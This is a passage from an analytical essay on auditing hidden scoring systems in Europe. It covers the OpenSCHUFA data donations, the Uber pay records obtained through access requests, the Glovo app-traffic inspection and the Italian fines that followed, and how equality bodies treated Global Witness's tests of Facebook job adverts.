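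Older people, women and people who rarely moved house tended to score better, according to an interview with the *Spiegel* journalist Patrick Stotz reposted by the AI Incident Database. The Open Knowledge Foundation acknowledged that it couldn't tell from the data exactly how these factors affected the score, or whether SCHUFA considered them separately or in combination.

The campaign also concluded that a scoring procedure must be broken if it gives poor scores to people without debts or defaults. That doesn't follow, because a score is a prediction, and someone who has never defaulted may still resemble people who later did. To show that the scores were wrong, the campaigners would have needed to know how many of these people later missed payments.

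#### Who donates

The newsrooms stressed that their sample was not representative. When people choose whether to donate their data, the sample can show a pattern that does not exist in the wider population.

Suppose a bureau gives a bad score to 10% of young men and 10% of older women, with 1,000 people in each group. All 100 young men with bad scores are annoyed enough to donate their reports, along with 100 of the 900 with good scores. One in five of the older women donates regardless of her score, so 20 of their 200 reports contain a bad score. In the donated data, 50% of the young men and 10% of the older women have bad scores, even though the bureau gives bad scores to both groups at the same rate.

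Self-selection would do less harm to an attempt to reconstruct the formula. If the reports listed everything SCHUFA used, two donors with the same entries would have the same score, however they came to donate. If their scores differed, the researchers would at least know that something was missing from the reports. The researchers also need enough donors with unusual combinations of entries, and the project had planned to appeal to underrepresented groups.

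The GDPR, which was meant to strengthen people's access to their data, began to apply in May 2018. The Open Knowledge Foundation reports that SCHUFA then gave people much less data than before, which made later donations useless to the project.

SCHUFA opposed the project from the start. In a 2018 statement in the trade journal bank und markt, it argued that publishing the formula would encourage abuse and fraud, because the people most interested in the details would be those who wanted to manipulate their own scores. The campaign did not work out the formula, as bank und markt (2018) noted that December.

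### What SCHUFA has disclosed since

SCHUFA has now published much of what OpenSCHUFA was looking for. Fiedler (2026) reported in March, in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, that SCHUFA was replacing its basic score with one that people can look up online and calculate themselves. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. It runs from 100 to 999 points, and consumers see the same score as the companies that buy it.

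SCHUFA's new score uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 pieces of data, according to the law firm PwC Legal. Missed payments and insolvencies count most. Someone with none gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled an overdue debt gets 100, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. If the debt is still open, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score.

Now that the criteria are published, an auditor no longer has to guess from donated reports how long a settled debt counts against someone. People can also dispute criteria that were previously hidden from them. vzbv examined complaints that German consumer advice centres received between March and May 2026. People objected that they lost points for moving house, changing bank or phone provider, or never having needed a credit card. A 22-year-old complained that the criteria treated ordinary facts about being young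 as risks, and one man asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Another man had a score of 695 despite having more than €300,000 in cash and no debts.

His question is the one the ban raises about unrelated contexts, and disclosure doesn't answer it. SCHUFA could reply that people who moved recently default more often, and a court would have to decide whether that makes someone's housing relevant to her credit. The complaints can't show how common such effects are, because vzbv selected especially striking cases.

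The new score might also fall outside the ban because a score that anyone can work out from a fixed table of points may not count as AI, although SCHUFA presumably used statistics to choose the points. A company that simplifies its score enough to explain it may therefore also remove it from the ban's scope.

From November 2026, a new § 37a in Germany's data protection act sets out more detailed rules on scoring, including which data a scorer may use. A complainant may find these rules easier to apply to a credit score than the ban on social scoring.

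### Pay records from 258 Uber drivers

The largest audit based on access requests dealt with pay. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK between 2016 and 2024. The UK has kept an equivalent of Article 15 since leaving the EU.

The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, to request their data and receive the replies. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems. The researchers removed names and other identifying details and worked out what the columns meant with help from drivers and organisers. They also held a session with 15 drivers to decide what to measure.

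They wanted to know what changed when Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", starting in London in February 2023. Until then, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, most recently 25%. Since then, Uber has set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers can't see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

The replies nevertheless contained the fares. No trip number linked a fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers matched them by time. They couldn't do this for the year starting in February 2022, because the column that had held the passenger's fare seemed to contain something else. A company can make a year of evidence unusable, even unintentionally, by changing how it fills in one column.

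| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, counting only pickups and trips | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare (fixed before, median after) | 25% | 29% |
| Fares minus drivers' pay, per hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs such as fuel. The last row compares a period from 2020 to early 2022 with one from 2023 to 2024, so inflation may account for some of the rise.

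Uber had maintained that its average share was stable, and the records show that the mean did stay at 25%. But Uber now took more than half of some fares and lost money on others, and it took a larger share of the expensive ones. For example, if it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. This pattern is visible only in records of single trips, not in Uber's weekly averages.

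Pooling also showed that the change affected drivers unequally. Of the 114 drivers with records for every month of the two years around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before, and neither hours nor experience clearly explained the difference. Drivers suspected that Uber offered less work to people who turned trips down, and the 21 whose pay rose did accept somewhat more trips. However, drivers who accept more trips also spend less time waiting, which could raise their hourly pay even if Uber did not penalize those who declined trips.

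Binns and colleagues also tested whether past trips could predict what a new trip would pay, scoring predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on those from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. The researchers took this as a sign that dynamic pricing had made drivers' experience worthless, at least for a while. There is some reason to doubt this, because a model trained on trips from 2017 still scored 0.79 on 2023, and it should have failed too if the new pricing had simply broken the old patterns. The confusion in the 2022 files may partly explain the difference.

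The study has no control group, and passenger demand and driver numbers changed over the same period, so it can't establish how much of the fall in pay was due to dynamic pricing. The drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and people who sign up with a campaign group may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The volunteers' age and sex roughly matched other figures on drivers, although they were somewhat younger.

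None of this amounts to social scoring, because the records show worse treatment but do not connect it to a score, and the conduct and the pay both belong to the same job. But Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on matching trips to drivers by their preferences or "behavioral patterns that they're showing us". A union could cite that remark to request any label or prediction that Uber derives from a driver's behavior, which would be more specific than requesting a pay history.

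In the United States, which has no federal equivalent of Article 15, *FairFare* (2025) describes a crowdsourcing tool that collected records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers recruited by labour organisers. Customers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 of that, or 55%, before tips. Uber doesn't publish when it changed its pricing in each area, so the researchers reported averages for all of 2017 to 2024 and did not compare pay before and after the changes.

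### Late, partial and refused replies

Many requests get poor answers. In one of vzbv's cases, a man wrote to SCHUFA in early April 2026 and had heard nothing by early May. Another man wanted to correct SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA asked him for a certificate he would have to pay for, and did not tell him where it had got the wrong information. Binns and colleagues warn that platforms often answered only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers, and advise researchers to work with an organisation that can handle such disputes.

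Welfare offices and tax authorities may have better grounds for withholding data, since national law can restrict access that would endanger an investigation. The person flagged by a Danish fraud model might therefore receive her travel records but not the model's result. An incomplete reply is also hard to recognise, because someone who receives twelve files and no score from a company can't tell whether it keeps no score or left it out.

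Companies can also refuse requests that are "excessive". The CJEU's *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered* (2026), a press release on the Brillen Rottler judgment of 19 March, explains when this applies to a person's first request. A man in Austria subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he regularly subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000 in compensation.

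The CJEU held that a first access request can be abusive if the company proves that the person made it to create grounds for compensation, rather than to find out about the processing and check whether it was lawful. Evidence can include a history of similar requests and claims, the time between providing the data and requesting access, and the reason for providing the data. *When access requests become abusive*, on the law blog datenschutz notizen, describes this as a strict test that companies will seldom meet.

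An auditor who opens an account only to request its data would look a little like the newsletter subscriber. But her purpose is to check the processing, which is what the right of access is for, and she can make that purpose easier to prove by writing down her research plan first and not claiming compensation. Earlier case law also supports her. MediaLaws' *Can the right of access be abused?* argues that Brillen Rottler must be read together with that case law, including a 2023 judgment in which the Court held that a patient who wanted his dental records to sue his dentist did not have to give a reason. In the Uber case, the Dutch courts likewise rejected the argument that drivers abused their rights by making requests together.

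In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a less generous rule as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package, which would let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts read "abuse", a company might use this wording against a driver who wants evidence for a wage claim, or a campaign that collects thousands of replies to reconstruct a score.

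### Combining requests with an experiment

A reply to a data access request can prove that a score exists and where its inputs came from more directly than any other outside evidence, but it doesn't show how the system treated other people. Records donated by many people allow that comparison, but with the same distortions that affected OpenSCHUFA.

An auditor could avoid most of these distortions by recruiting volunteers before any of them knew their scores. Suppose an insurer keeps an unpublished reliability score from 0 to 1,000, and the auditor suspects that changing internet provider lowers it. Every volunteer requests their data. The auditor then picks half at random to change provider, and everyone requests their data again some months later. Changes to the scoring formula in the meantime would affect both halves alike.

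This needs far fewer people than an experiment that counts refusals, because a score can register an effect too small to change a decision. If people's scores typically drift by about 20 points between the two requests (the standard deviation), and changing provider costs 10 points, the number she needs in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 10² ≈ 63

or 126 people altogether, compared with about 580 for the experiment on refusals. She would need more if some volunteers got no usable reply, and the insurer might object that the second request came too soon, as the GDPR expects people to leave reasonable intervals.

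Nobody appears to have tried this on a hidden score. Even if it worked, the volunteers would have lost 10 points, perhaps without any further harm. To find out whether the lower score harmed them, the auditor would have to ask which companies received it and then compare the offers those companies made. A 10-point difference may well be too small to have a visible effect on the offers.

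## Inspecting an app for a hidden score

A company that leaves a score out of its reply to a data access request may still be sending it to the person's phone. The messages an app exchanges with the company's servers often contain more than the screen displays. With a user's permission, technicians can record these messages and search them for anything that looks like a score. They may find the score itself, but not the model that calculates it, which stays on the company's servers.

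### How the recording works

The main obstacle is encryption, which stops anyone between the phone and the server from reading the messages. Technicians get around it with a proxy, a program placed between the two. They set up the phone to trust the proxy's certificate, the digital document that normally proves a server's identity. The app then encrypts its messages for the proxy, which decrypts them, saves a copy and passes them on to the real server. The saved messages are often lists of named fields, such as "email" or "cityCode", each with a value, so even someone without special training can notice a field called "rating".

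Some apps do not connect through a proxy because they accept only certificates that their developers have approved, a precaution called certificate pinning. Technicians can alter the app while it runs so that it skips this check. They can use the same technique to log each time the app requests the phone's location.

Scanning an app's code is quicker but reveals less. Exodus Privacy's *Glovo* (2025), a scan of the delivery company Glovo's customer app, found code from seven trackers, which are software that collects data about users. It also listed 25 permissions, including one for the phone's precise location. A scan shows what an app could collect, but not what it sends or when.

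### A courier's account at Glovo

The Spanish company Glovo operates in Italy through its subsidiary Foodinho. Priori (2024), in *Reverse engineering per le masse*, recounts that a courier lost access to the app the day after taking part in a strike. The company blamed a technical error. When the courier's lawyer requested the data it held, the company replied that it had kept only contract and registration details.

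Priori belongs to Reversing.works, a group that analyses digital platforms, called Tracking Exposed until 2023. The group couldn't record traffic from a closed account, so a volunteer agreed to share a working one. Priori ran the courier app on a clean Android device instead of the volunteer's own phone and left it untouched for 48 hours.

The recordings from July 2021 contained a message to Glovo's servers that listed the volunteer's name, phone number and city, along with a "rating" of 4.5. The app had also read the device's location at two in the morning. It sent location data to Braze, a company that Glovo used to send messages to couriers.

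When the group repeated the test in September 2022, code from another company, mParticle, would not connect through the proxy. Priori disabled the check that blocked the connection and found that mParticle was also receiving the location. A third test in July 2023 gave similar results. Glovo released a new version of the app about once a week, so any single recording soon went out of date. Priori still argues that the repeated tests show the findings were not accidental.

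AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reported that the researchers called the field a "hidden rating score". It didn't match the "excellence score" that couriers could see in the app, or the other score the researchers knew of. Glovo declined to comment, and the article described the hidden score as active and as rating couriers' performance. The recordings didn't support such a strong claim, because 4.5 looks like a good mark out of five, but one number from one account can't show what it measures or whether anyone uses it.

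### What inspectors found behind the rating

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021, a few weeks before the group's first recording. According to QuotidianoPiù (2024), the case concerned profiling, scores assigned to workers and a lack of transparency. The authority had inspected the company in 2019 and found that it used the excellence score to make automated decisions without the safeguards the GDPR requires. A Milan court annulled the Garante's decision in April 2022. Italy's highest court overturned that ruling in September 2023, and the Garante's decision became final when Foodinho didn't take the case back to the lower court.

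By then the authority was investigating Foodinho again. Sebastian Galassi, a courier, had died after a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery for the company. Two days later the system automatically sent his account a message saying that Glovo had deactivated it because he had broken the terms and conditions. Press reports of this led to inspections in December 2022 and in February and March 2023.

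In July 2023 the authority received a report about the courier app, and its inspectors returned to examine the app itself. The resulting decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), doesn't name the sender. But Reversing.works had reported its findings to the authority, and the inspectors checked the same field and outside companies, so the report very probably came from the group.

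The rating turned out to be a dummy. Foodinho's representatives first told the inspectors that they didn't know what it meant. They later explained that it was left over from an older version of the app, and that the system had given every courier in Italy the same 4.5 since 2021. The inspectors also found a real rating, between 0 and 1, which the system calculated from customers' feedback. Glovo used this rating in countries with a different way of organising work, called "flex". In Italy the system calculated it, but the company did not use it.

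The recordings had therefore captured a meaningless number and couldn't reach the real rating, which was stored in a database. Recording a few more volunteers might have revealed that the number was a dummy, since couriers with very different records would all have had exactly 4.5.

The authority still held the dummy unlawful because companies may process only accurate personal data that they need. Foodinho removed it in January 2024. When setting the fine, the authority counted against Foodinho that the company had not known about the rating or about some of the data that the app sent out.

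The evidence supported the group's findings about location much better. The authority established that the app had sent couriers' locations to Google Maps and Braze outside working hours without their knowledge. Until 22 August 2023, this happened even when the app wasn't open. Foodinho attributed the transfers to technical errors and said it did not use the off-shift locations collected through Google Maps.

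### The score that did affect work

Couriers could already see the score that mattered, the excellence score. It ran from 0 to 5 and covered the last 28 days on which a courier had used the platform. It had four components, whose weights varied from city to city.

| Component | What it measured | Weight in Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer rating | Feedback from customers | 33% |
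| High-demand slots | Work during the six busiest hours of the week | 17% |
| No-shows | Booked shifts for which the courier didn't check in | 5% |

The busiest hours were usually dinner time on Saturday and Sunday. A courier in Florence who never worked then could lose up to 0.85 points (17% of 5). The system also rescaled each score relative to those of the city's other couriers, so a courier's score could presumably fall because others had worked more.

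New shifts opened for booking on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and couriers with higher scores had priority. According to Foodinho's own figures, many shifts filled up, including some every day in Rome and Milan, so a low score meant less work. The company maintained, however, that couriers chose their shifts freely.

The company also argued that people supervised the system, and submitted an expert report that found 198 manual changes across Italy in a week. Garante Privacy considered this far too few for a workforce of thousands, and noted that the changes did not concern how the system assigned the score. It concluded that the excellence score, the allocation of orders, the blocking of accounts and some deactivations were all automated decisions. Foodinho hadn't given couriers a proper way to get a human to intervene or to contest the outcome.

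Foodinho's own logs showed that operators had cut couriers off for a "bad rating". The company had assured the authority that it did not block or deactivate anyone in Italy for this reason. Operators had also cut couriers off for handing orders back, although Italian law forbids platforms to exclude people for declining work. The bad ratings can hardly have been the dummy, which was the same for everyone, so the operators were presumably reacting to customers' feedback or the excellence score. The logs connected ratings with lost accounts, and recordings of the app could not have shown that connection.

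The inspectors also learned that the platform kept data on deactivated couriers going back to 2016, including maps of their deliveries, so the reply to the striking courier's lawyer was probably incomplete. No one has explained why that courier lost the account.

### The fine and what followed

The authority fined Foodinho €5 million. Much of the decision was based on what the inspectors had learned before they examined the app, but the technical findings very probably led them to the dummy rating, the transfers to outside companies and the tracking outside working hours. *Exercising workers' rights in algorithmic management systems* (2023), a report for the European Trade Union Institute on the case, recommends this combination of unions, reverse engineering and data protection authorities.

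The authority ordered Foodinho to let couriers challenge automated decisions, check regularly that its algorithms were accurate, and prevent discriminatory use of customers' feedback. The company also had to turn off location tracking when the app was running in the background, and find out exactly what data the outside companies' code was exchanging. The Centro Diritti Umani, a human rights centre at the University of Padua, reports that Foodinho chose to pay a reduced fine rather than contest these measures. Under the decision, settling early halved the fine to €2.5 million. The authority gave the company 90 more days to comply.

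Foodinho has since faced a separate case about pay. In February 2026 it came under judicial control over alleged labour exploitation, and in June it asked a judge to lift it, according to Domani's *Glovo, i pm di Milano*. Prosecutors objected in August. They argued that about 30% of couriers' activity still went unpaid and that the company should hire couriers as employees, as Sky TG24's *Glovo, pm Milano* (2026) reported.

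EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* announced a plan to use the Italian decision with unions in other countries where Glovo operates, such as Spain, Romania and Croatia. A country with the "flex" model would be the most interesting to inspect, because the hidden rating may actually affect people's work there.

### Connecting a score with worse treatment

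Given Glovo's dummy field, an auditor who finds a field called "rating" should first check that it varies between people and changes with their conduct. If it does, she has good evidence that the company evaluates people, but she still doesn't know how the company calculates the rating or whether a low one does any harm.

To find out, she could ask ten couriers to record the field every week for three months, along with the shifts still free when they could first book. If a courier's choice of shifts shrinks each time the number falls, the company is probably using the number or something closely related to it. Counting the shifts people worked would be less reliable, because a courier who falls ill works less and may also lose points, so both could fall even if the company ignored the number.

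Deactivations are harder to study in a small group. Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in 2022, when about 36,500 couriers were active. At that rate, a group of ten couriers would more likely than not see no deactivations in three months. They would probably see a few temporary blocks, since there were 53,861, but many had mundane causes such as an expired document.

A recording can't show a score that the company keeps only on its servers, and it could miss one that the app loads only at certain moments. Priori's device sat idle for 48 hours, so the recording might not include messages that the app exchanges when a courier books a shift or accepts an order.

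A courier who lends her account to technicians could also lose her income, because Foodinho treated signs that an account had been passed to someone else as grounds for deactivating it. Recording the traffic on her own phone while she works would reduce that risk and capture more of the messages, but it would expose more of her private data to the technicians.

### Work data for work decisions

The excellence score might not be social scoring, even with the inspectors' evidence. It evaluated people on their behaviour over 28 days, and those with low scores got less work. But the data came from deliveries and the score affected access to deliveries, so the context was the same. This was also true of the fraud score that Ola's drivers uncovered through access requests. The excellence score may also not count as an AI system, because it was a weighted sum of four components.

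The locations recorded at night are the most promising lead. If a platform gave fewer shifts to couriers who were out at two in the morning, it would be using their private lives to decide about their work, which looks much more like using data from an unrelated context. The recordings show that the app collected such data, but nothing suggests that the data affected anyone's score, and location isn't among the excellence score's four components. Glovo states in its privacy notice for couriers that it may use location data for evaluation "in connection with the deliveries performed".

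A courier could argue instead that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate. In November 2023 a court in Palermo found three components of the excellence score discriminatory: contribution, high-demand slots and no-shows. The ruling would help her show the score was unfair, though it wouldn't settle the matter. The Italian authority made both its decisions before the ban took effect, so it could not apply it.

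## How courts and regulators have treated evidence from outside

The Italian authority found out what Glovo's rating meant because it could demand Foodinho's records. A courier who sues a platform, or a woman who sues an employer, usually has to manage without such records. European equality law partly makes up for this disadvantage. If the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side has to prove that it did not discriminate.

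The accuser has to prove those first facts in the ordinary way, for instance that women in a firm earn less on average than men in the same grade, but she does not have to prove the cause. The employer can answer that something other than sex explains the gap. In a case of indirect discrimination, it can also argue that its apparently neutral rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The employer loses if it proves neither, even if the court never learns how its system works.

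The rule suits black-box evidence well, but it protects people only on certain grounds. The EU's equality directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only sex and racial or ethnic origin for goods and services. The rule doesn't help a tenant who loses access to the laundry because she comes home late, unless the landlord's system also puts a protected group at a greater disadvantage. Member states also don't have to apply the rule in criminal cases.

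### Danfoss, Meister and the first facts

The rule grew out of a pay dispute at the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, which the Court of Justice decided in 1989 (case C-109/88). Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, plus individual supplements for factors such as flexibility, training and length of service. Workers knew what they earned but not how the company had calculated their supplements. Their union compared the pay of 157 people and found that men earned 6.85% more on average than women in the same grades.

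The Court held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, women would have no effective way to enforce equal pay.

Danfoss could meet that burden only by revealing how it applied its criteria. The Court held that the company could reward length of service without special justification, and could reward training or willingness to work varying hours if it showed that these mattered for the tasks in question. But if rewarding the quality of people's work systematically disadvantaged women, the company must have misused the criterion, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally poorer.

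A secret scoring formula closely resembles those supplements, but secrecy alone would not shift the burden, because the accuser must also show the gap. In the 1993 *Enderby* judgment, about the pay of speech therapists in the British health service, the Court left it to national judges to decide whether the figures cover enough people and reflect more than chance or a short-term phenomenon. A significance test addresses only chance, so a judge might still be unpersuaded by results from eight accounts, or by an effect like the one in Google's career-coaching ads, which had mostly disappeared two months later.

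In 2006 Galina Meister, a systems engineer born in Russia, twice answered a German company's advert for a software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. In 2012 the Court of Justice held, in case C-415/10, that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything among the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. The court could also consider that the company did not dispute that her qualifications matched the advert, and that it had not interviewed her either time.

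A company's refusal to disclose information can therefore strengthen a case, but the Court did not suggest that a refusal alone could establish one. A data access request would have helped Meister only a little, because it would have produced her own file and not the successful applicant's. In a discrimination case, an evasive reply to such a request might count against the company in the same way as the refusal did.

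A company's public statements can also serve as initial evidence of discrimination. In the *Feryn* case of 2008, a director of a Belgian firm that installed doors had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court held that this statement was enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, although no rejected applicant had come forward. The firm could still try to prove that its actual hiring practice was different. A vendor that advertises a score which marks down a protected group might face a similar presumption.

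National laws differ on evidence from testers who never wanted the job or flat they applied for. French criminal law expressly allows a conviction even if the person who was refused had applied only to expose discrimination, provided there is proof of the refusal. The provision refers to people who applied, so it is less clear whether it covers an auditor who uses invented profiles.

### How Global Witness tested Facebook's job adverts

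The fullest test of these rules on an algorithm concerns who sees job adverts on Facebook. The campaign organisation Global Witness bought adverts that linked to real vacancies. It asked Facebook to show them to adults in the relevant country and to aim for clicks on the link, without specifying gender. Facebook's software then chose who saw each advert.

Global Witness first ran the test in the UK. It later repeated the test with adverts in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and again in the UK, according to Ekklesia, a British news and comment site. The table combines Ekklesia's figures with those for the first British test, from Turner's *Facebook Accused of Sexism With Targeted Job Ads*.

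| Where the advert ran | Job | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| UK, earlier test | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK, earlier test | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |
| France | Psychologist | 12% men |
| Six countries together | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| Six countries together | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |

The simple design avoided several problems that had troubled earlier audits. The researchers who found the career-coaching ads couldn't tell whether Google or the advertiser had favoured men. Global Witness placed its own ads, so it knew that the advertiser had not targeted either sex. *CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* (2023), from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, notes that the figures came from Ads Manager, the tool Facebook uses to tell advertisers who saw their ads. Because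 Meta owns Facebook, it would be hard for Meta to claim that the figures were invented.

Comparing the jobs also rules out a surplus of women among Dutch Facebook users as the explanation. A surplus would raise women's share of the audience for every advert, but they were 97% of the audience for the receptionist job and at most 21% for the chef's.

The test can't show which part of Facebook's system caused the difference. The adverts differed in their words and links as well as in the job, and other advertisers may have been bidding more for women's attention at some moments than at others. Men may also click on adverts for mechanics' jobs more often, in which case a system optimised for clicks would learn to show those adverts to men. Global Witness records that a Facebook spokesperson gave a similar explanation after the British test, saying the system tried to show people the adverts that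 would interest them most. The percentages also can't show what the software had inferred about any one person.

The explanation, if correct, accounts for the gap but does not remove it. A woman who would have applied for the mechanic's job never learns of it because other women have clicked on such adverts less often. Global Witness also pointed to similar results by AlgorithmWatch and academic researchers in France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, so the gap is unlikely to be a quirk of its own adverts.

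### The Dutch ruling on Meta

In June 2023, human rights groups filed four complaints in Europe based on this research. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a women's rights foundation, filed one with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, an announcement by their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, described the algorithm as a black box and asked the Institute to examine it for gender and age discrimination.

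The Institute ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary was indirectly discriminating by gender. It first had to settle whether equality law applied, since Facebook was not the employer and did not decide whom to hire. The Institute treated showing job adverts to users as a service, and Dutch law forbids service providers from discriminating by gender.

The Institute then applied the rule about proof. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, it agreed that Global Witness's research had established the presumption of indirect discrimination and found that Meta had failed to refute it. Meta acknowledged that data on gender could be part of the algorithm. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta did not refute that such data could lead the algorithm to promote stereotypes. Because the algorithm learns from what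 users click, the Institute saw a risk that it would reinforce those stereotypes unless someone watched for them.

The Institute concluded from that risk that Meta had a duty to monitor how far its algorithm stereotyped people and to take measures to neutralise the effect. It found that Meta had not shown that it did so. This duty went well beyond explaining Global Witness's numbers. A company in that position can't defend itself by saying its system is too complicated to understand, because the Institute expected it to have studied the system before anyone complained.

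The Institute's reasoning would be useful against other opaque systems, including some that score people, but the Institute did not have to decide whether Facebook had scored anyone or where the data came from. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) quotes a 2020 blog post in which Facebook said it selected adverts partly by people's "behavior on and off" the platform. Someone arguing that this was social scoring would start with that statement. They would then have to show which behaviour affected the job adverts and address the Commission's view that ordinary targeted advertising is lawful.

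### The French decision and Meta's objections

Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that the French complaint came from Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. They filed it with the Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints. On 10 October 2025 the authority concluded that Facebook's system for distributing job offers "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Like the Dutch Institute, it classified this as indirect discrimination.

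Two equality bodies, applying different national laws, have accepted the same kind of evidence from the same organisation. Together, the decisions are stronger support for such evidence than a single ruling, but both concerned the same company and largely the same tests. Neither shows how a court would treat a weaker gap, or one that an auditor measured with fake accounts instead of the company's own figures.

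Meta rejected the French decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Its best-known defence dates from 2023, when a spokesperson told CNN that Meta did not allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender. Meta said this restriction applied in over 40 countries and territories in Europe, including France and the Netherlands, as well as in the United States and Canada. This defence does not address Global Witness's finding, because Global Witness found a gap without targeting anyone by gender. The gap must therefore have arisen after the advertiser had made its choices.

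Both decisions lack legal force. The Institute's decisions are advisory, although news reports stated that Facebook "must" revise its algorithm after the Dutch ruling. The Défenseur des droits could likewise only recommend that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make their job adverts non-discriminatory. Kumararajah writes in *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that Meta had three months to outline its measures, a period that ended around January 2026. If Meta's answer was unsatisfactory, the French authority could publicise that, but only a court could compel the company to act.

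A binding settlement in the United States went further. The Justice Department had sued Meta over how Facebook distributed housing adverts, and Meta agreed to develop a system to reduce the disparities. The Dutch and French recommendations therefore ask Meta for something it had already agreed to build for housing adverts in the United States. The complainants could use the Dutch and French decisions as evidence in a civil suit, where a judge would have to apply the same rule about proof but could reach a different conclusion.

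### Deliveroo, a Finnish loan and a dating app

A court in Bologna had used the presumption against a scoring system several years earlier, in a binding decision. Three unions sued the delivery company Deliveroo over the ranking that decided when riders could book their shifts. Riders with good statistics could book from 11 a.m. on Monday, while others had to wait until 3 or 5 p.m. and take what was left. The ranking measured how often riders worked at the busiest times and how reliable they were. A rider lost reliability by cancelling a booked shift less than 24 hours before it began or by failing to log in within its first 15 minutes.

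The court ruled on 31 December 2020 that Deliveroo's ranking system discriminated indirectly because it treated every absence alike. A rider who joined a strike, was ill or was looking after a child fell in the ranking just as one who overslept did. Deliveroo did make exceptions for accidents at work and faults in the app, which the judge took as proof that the company could take reasons into account when it wanted to.

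The unions knew the booking times and the rules riders had to follow, but not the formula. Deliveroo did not show the court how the algorithm worked, and the judge held that this omission ruled out any closer examination of its defence. The court awarded the unions €50,000, although Deliveroo had by then stopped using the ranking. The court did not need a statistical test, because the rule's effect on strikers followed from the rule itself. An auditor who can learn a scoring rule from a company's instructions to its workers may not need an experiment.

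The Deliveroo case comes close to social scoring because the system evaluated conduct over time and people lost work as a result. As with Glovo's excellence score, however, the data came from the same job that the consequence affected. The unions won because striking expresses a belief that equality law protects. A rider ranked low for a reason the law doesn't protect could not have relied on the presumption.

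A Finnish case from 2018 was decided on statistics that the accused company itself used. A credit company refused a man who wanted to buy building materials online on credit, although he had no record of missed payments. The company had scored him by the payment records of people who shared his age, sex, first language and place of residence. Men had more defaults than women, and Finnish speakers had more than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

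Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, payable if the company continued. The tribunal objected that the company had judged the man by other people's conduct without assessing his own income and finances. It did not dispute that the groups differed on average.

An insurer or lender accused of social scoring will often answer that its data predict losses, and a paired test can't refute that. The Finnish decision shows that a tribunal can accept the prediction and still reject the scoring. Finnish law also protects people on more grounds than the EU directives do, including language and "other personal characteristics". This open list brings equality law much closer in scope to the ban on social scoring, which isn't confined to protected groups. But the tribunal knew the scoring factors. An outsider who saw only the refusal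 would have had to submit many applications to discover them, and a credit company would have checked the applicants' identities.

Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it was allowed to correct a probable bias in its own algorithm. The algorithm predicts how likely two people are to like each other and shows each user a handful of profiles a day. After some users complained in a survey that they saw little ethnic diversity, Breeze checked its app and concluded that it probably showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones.

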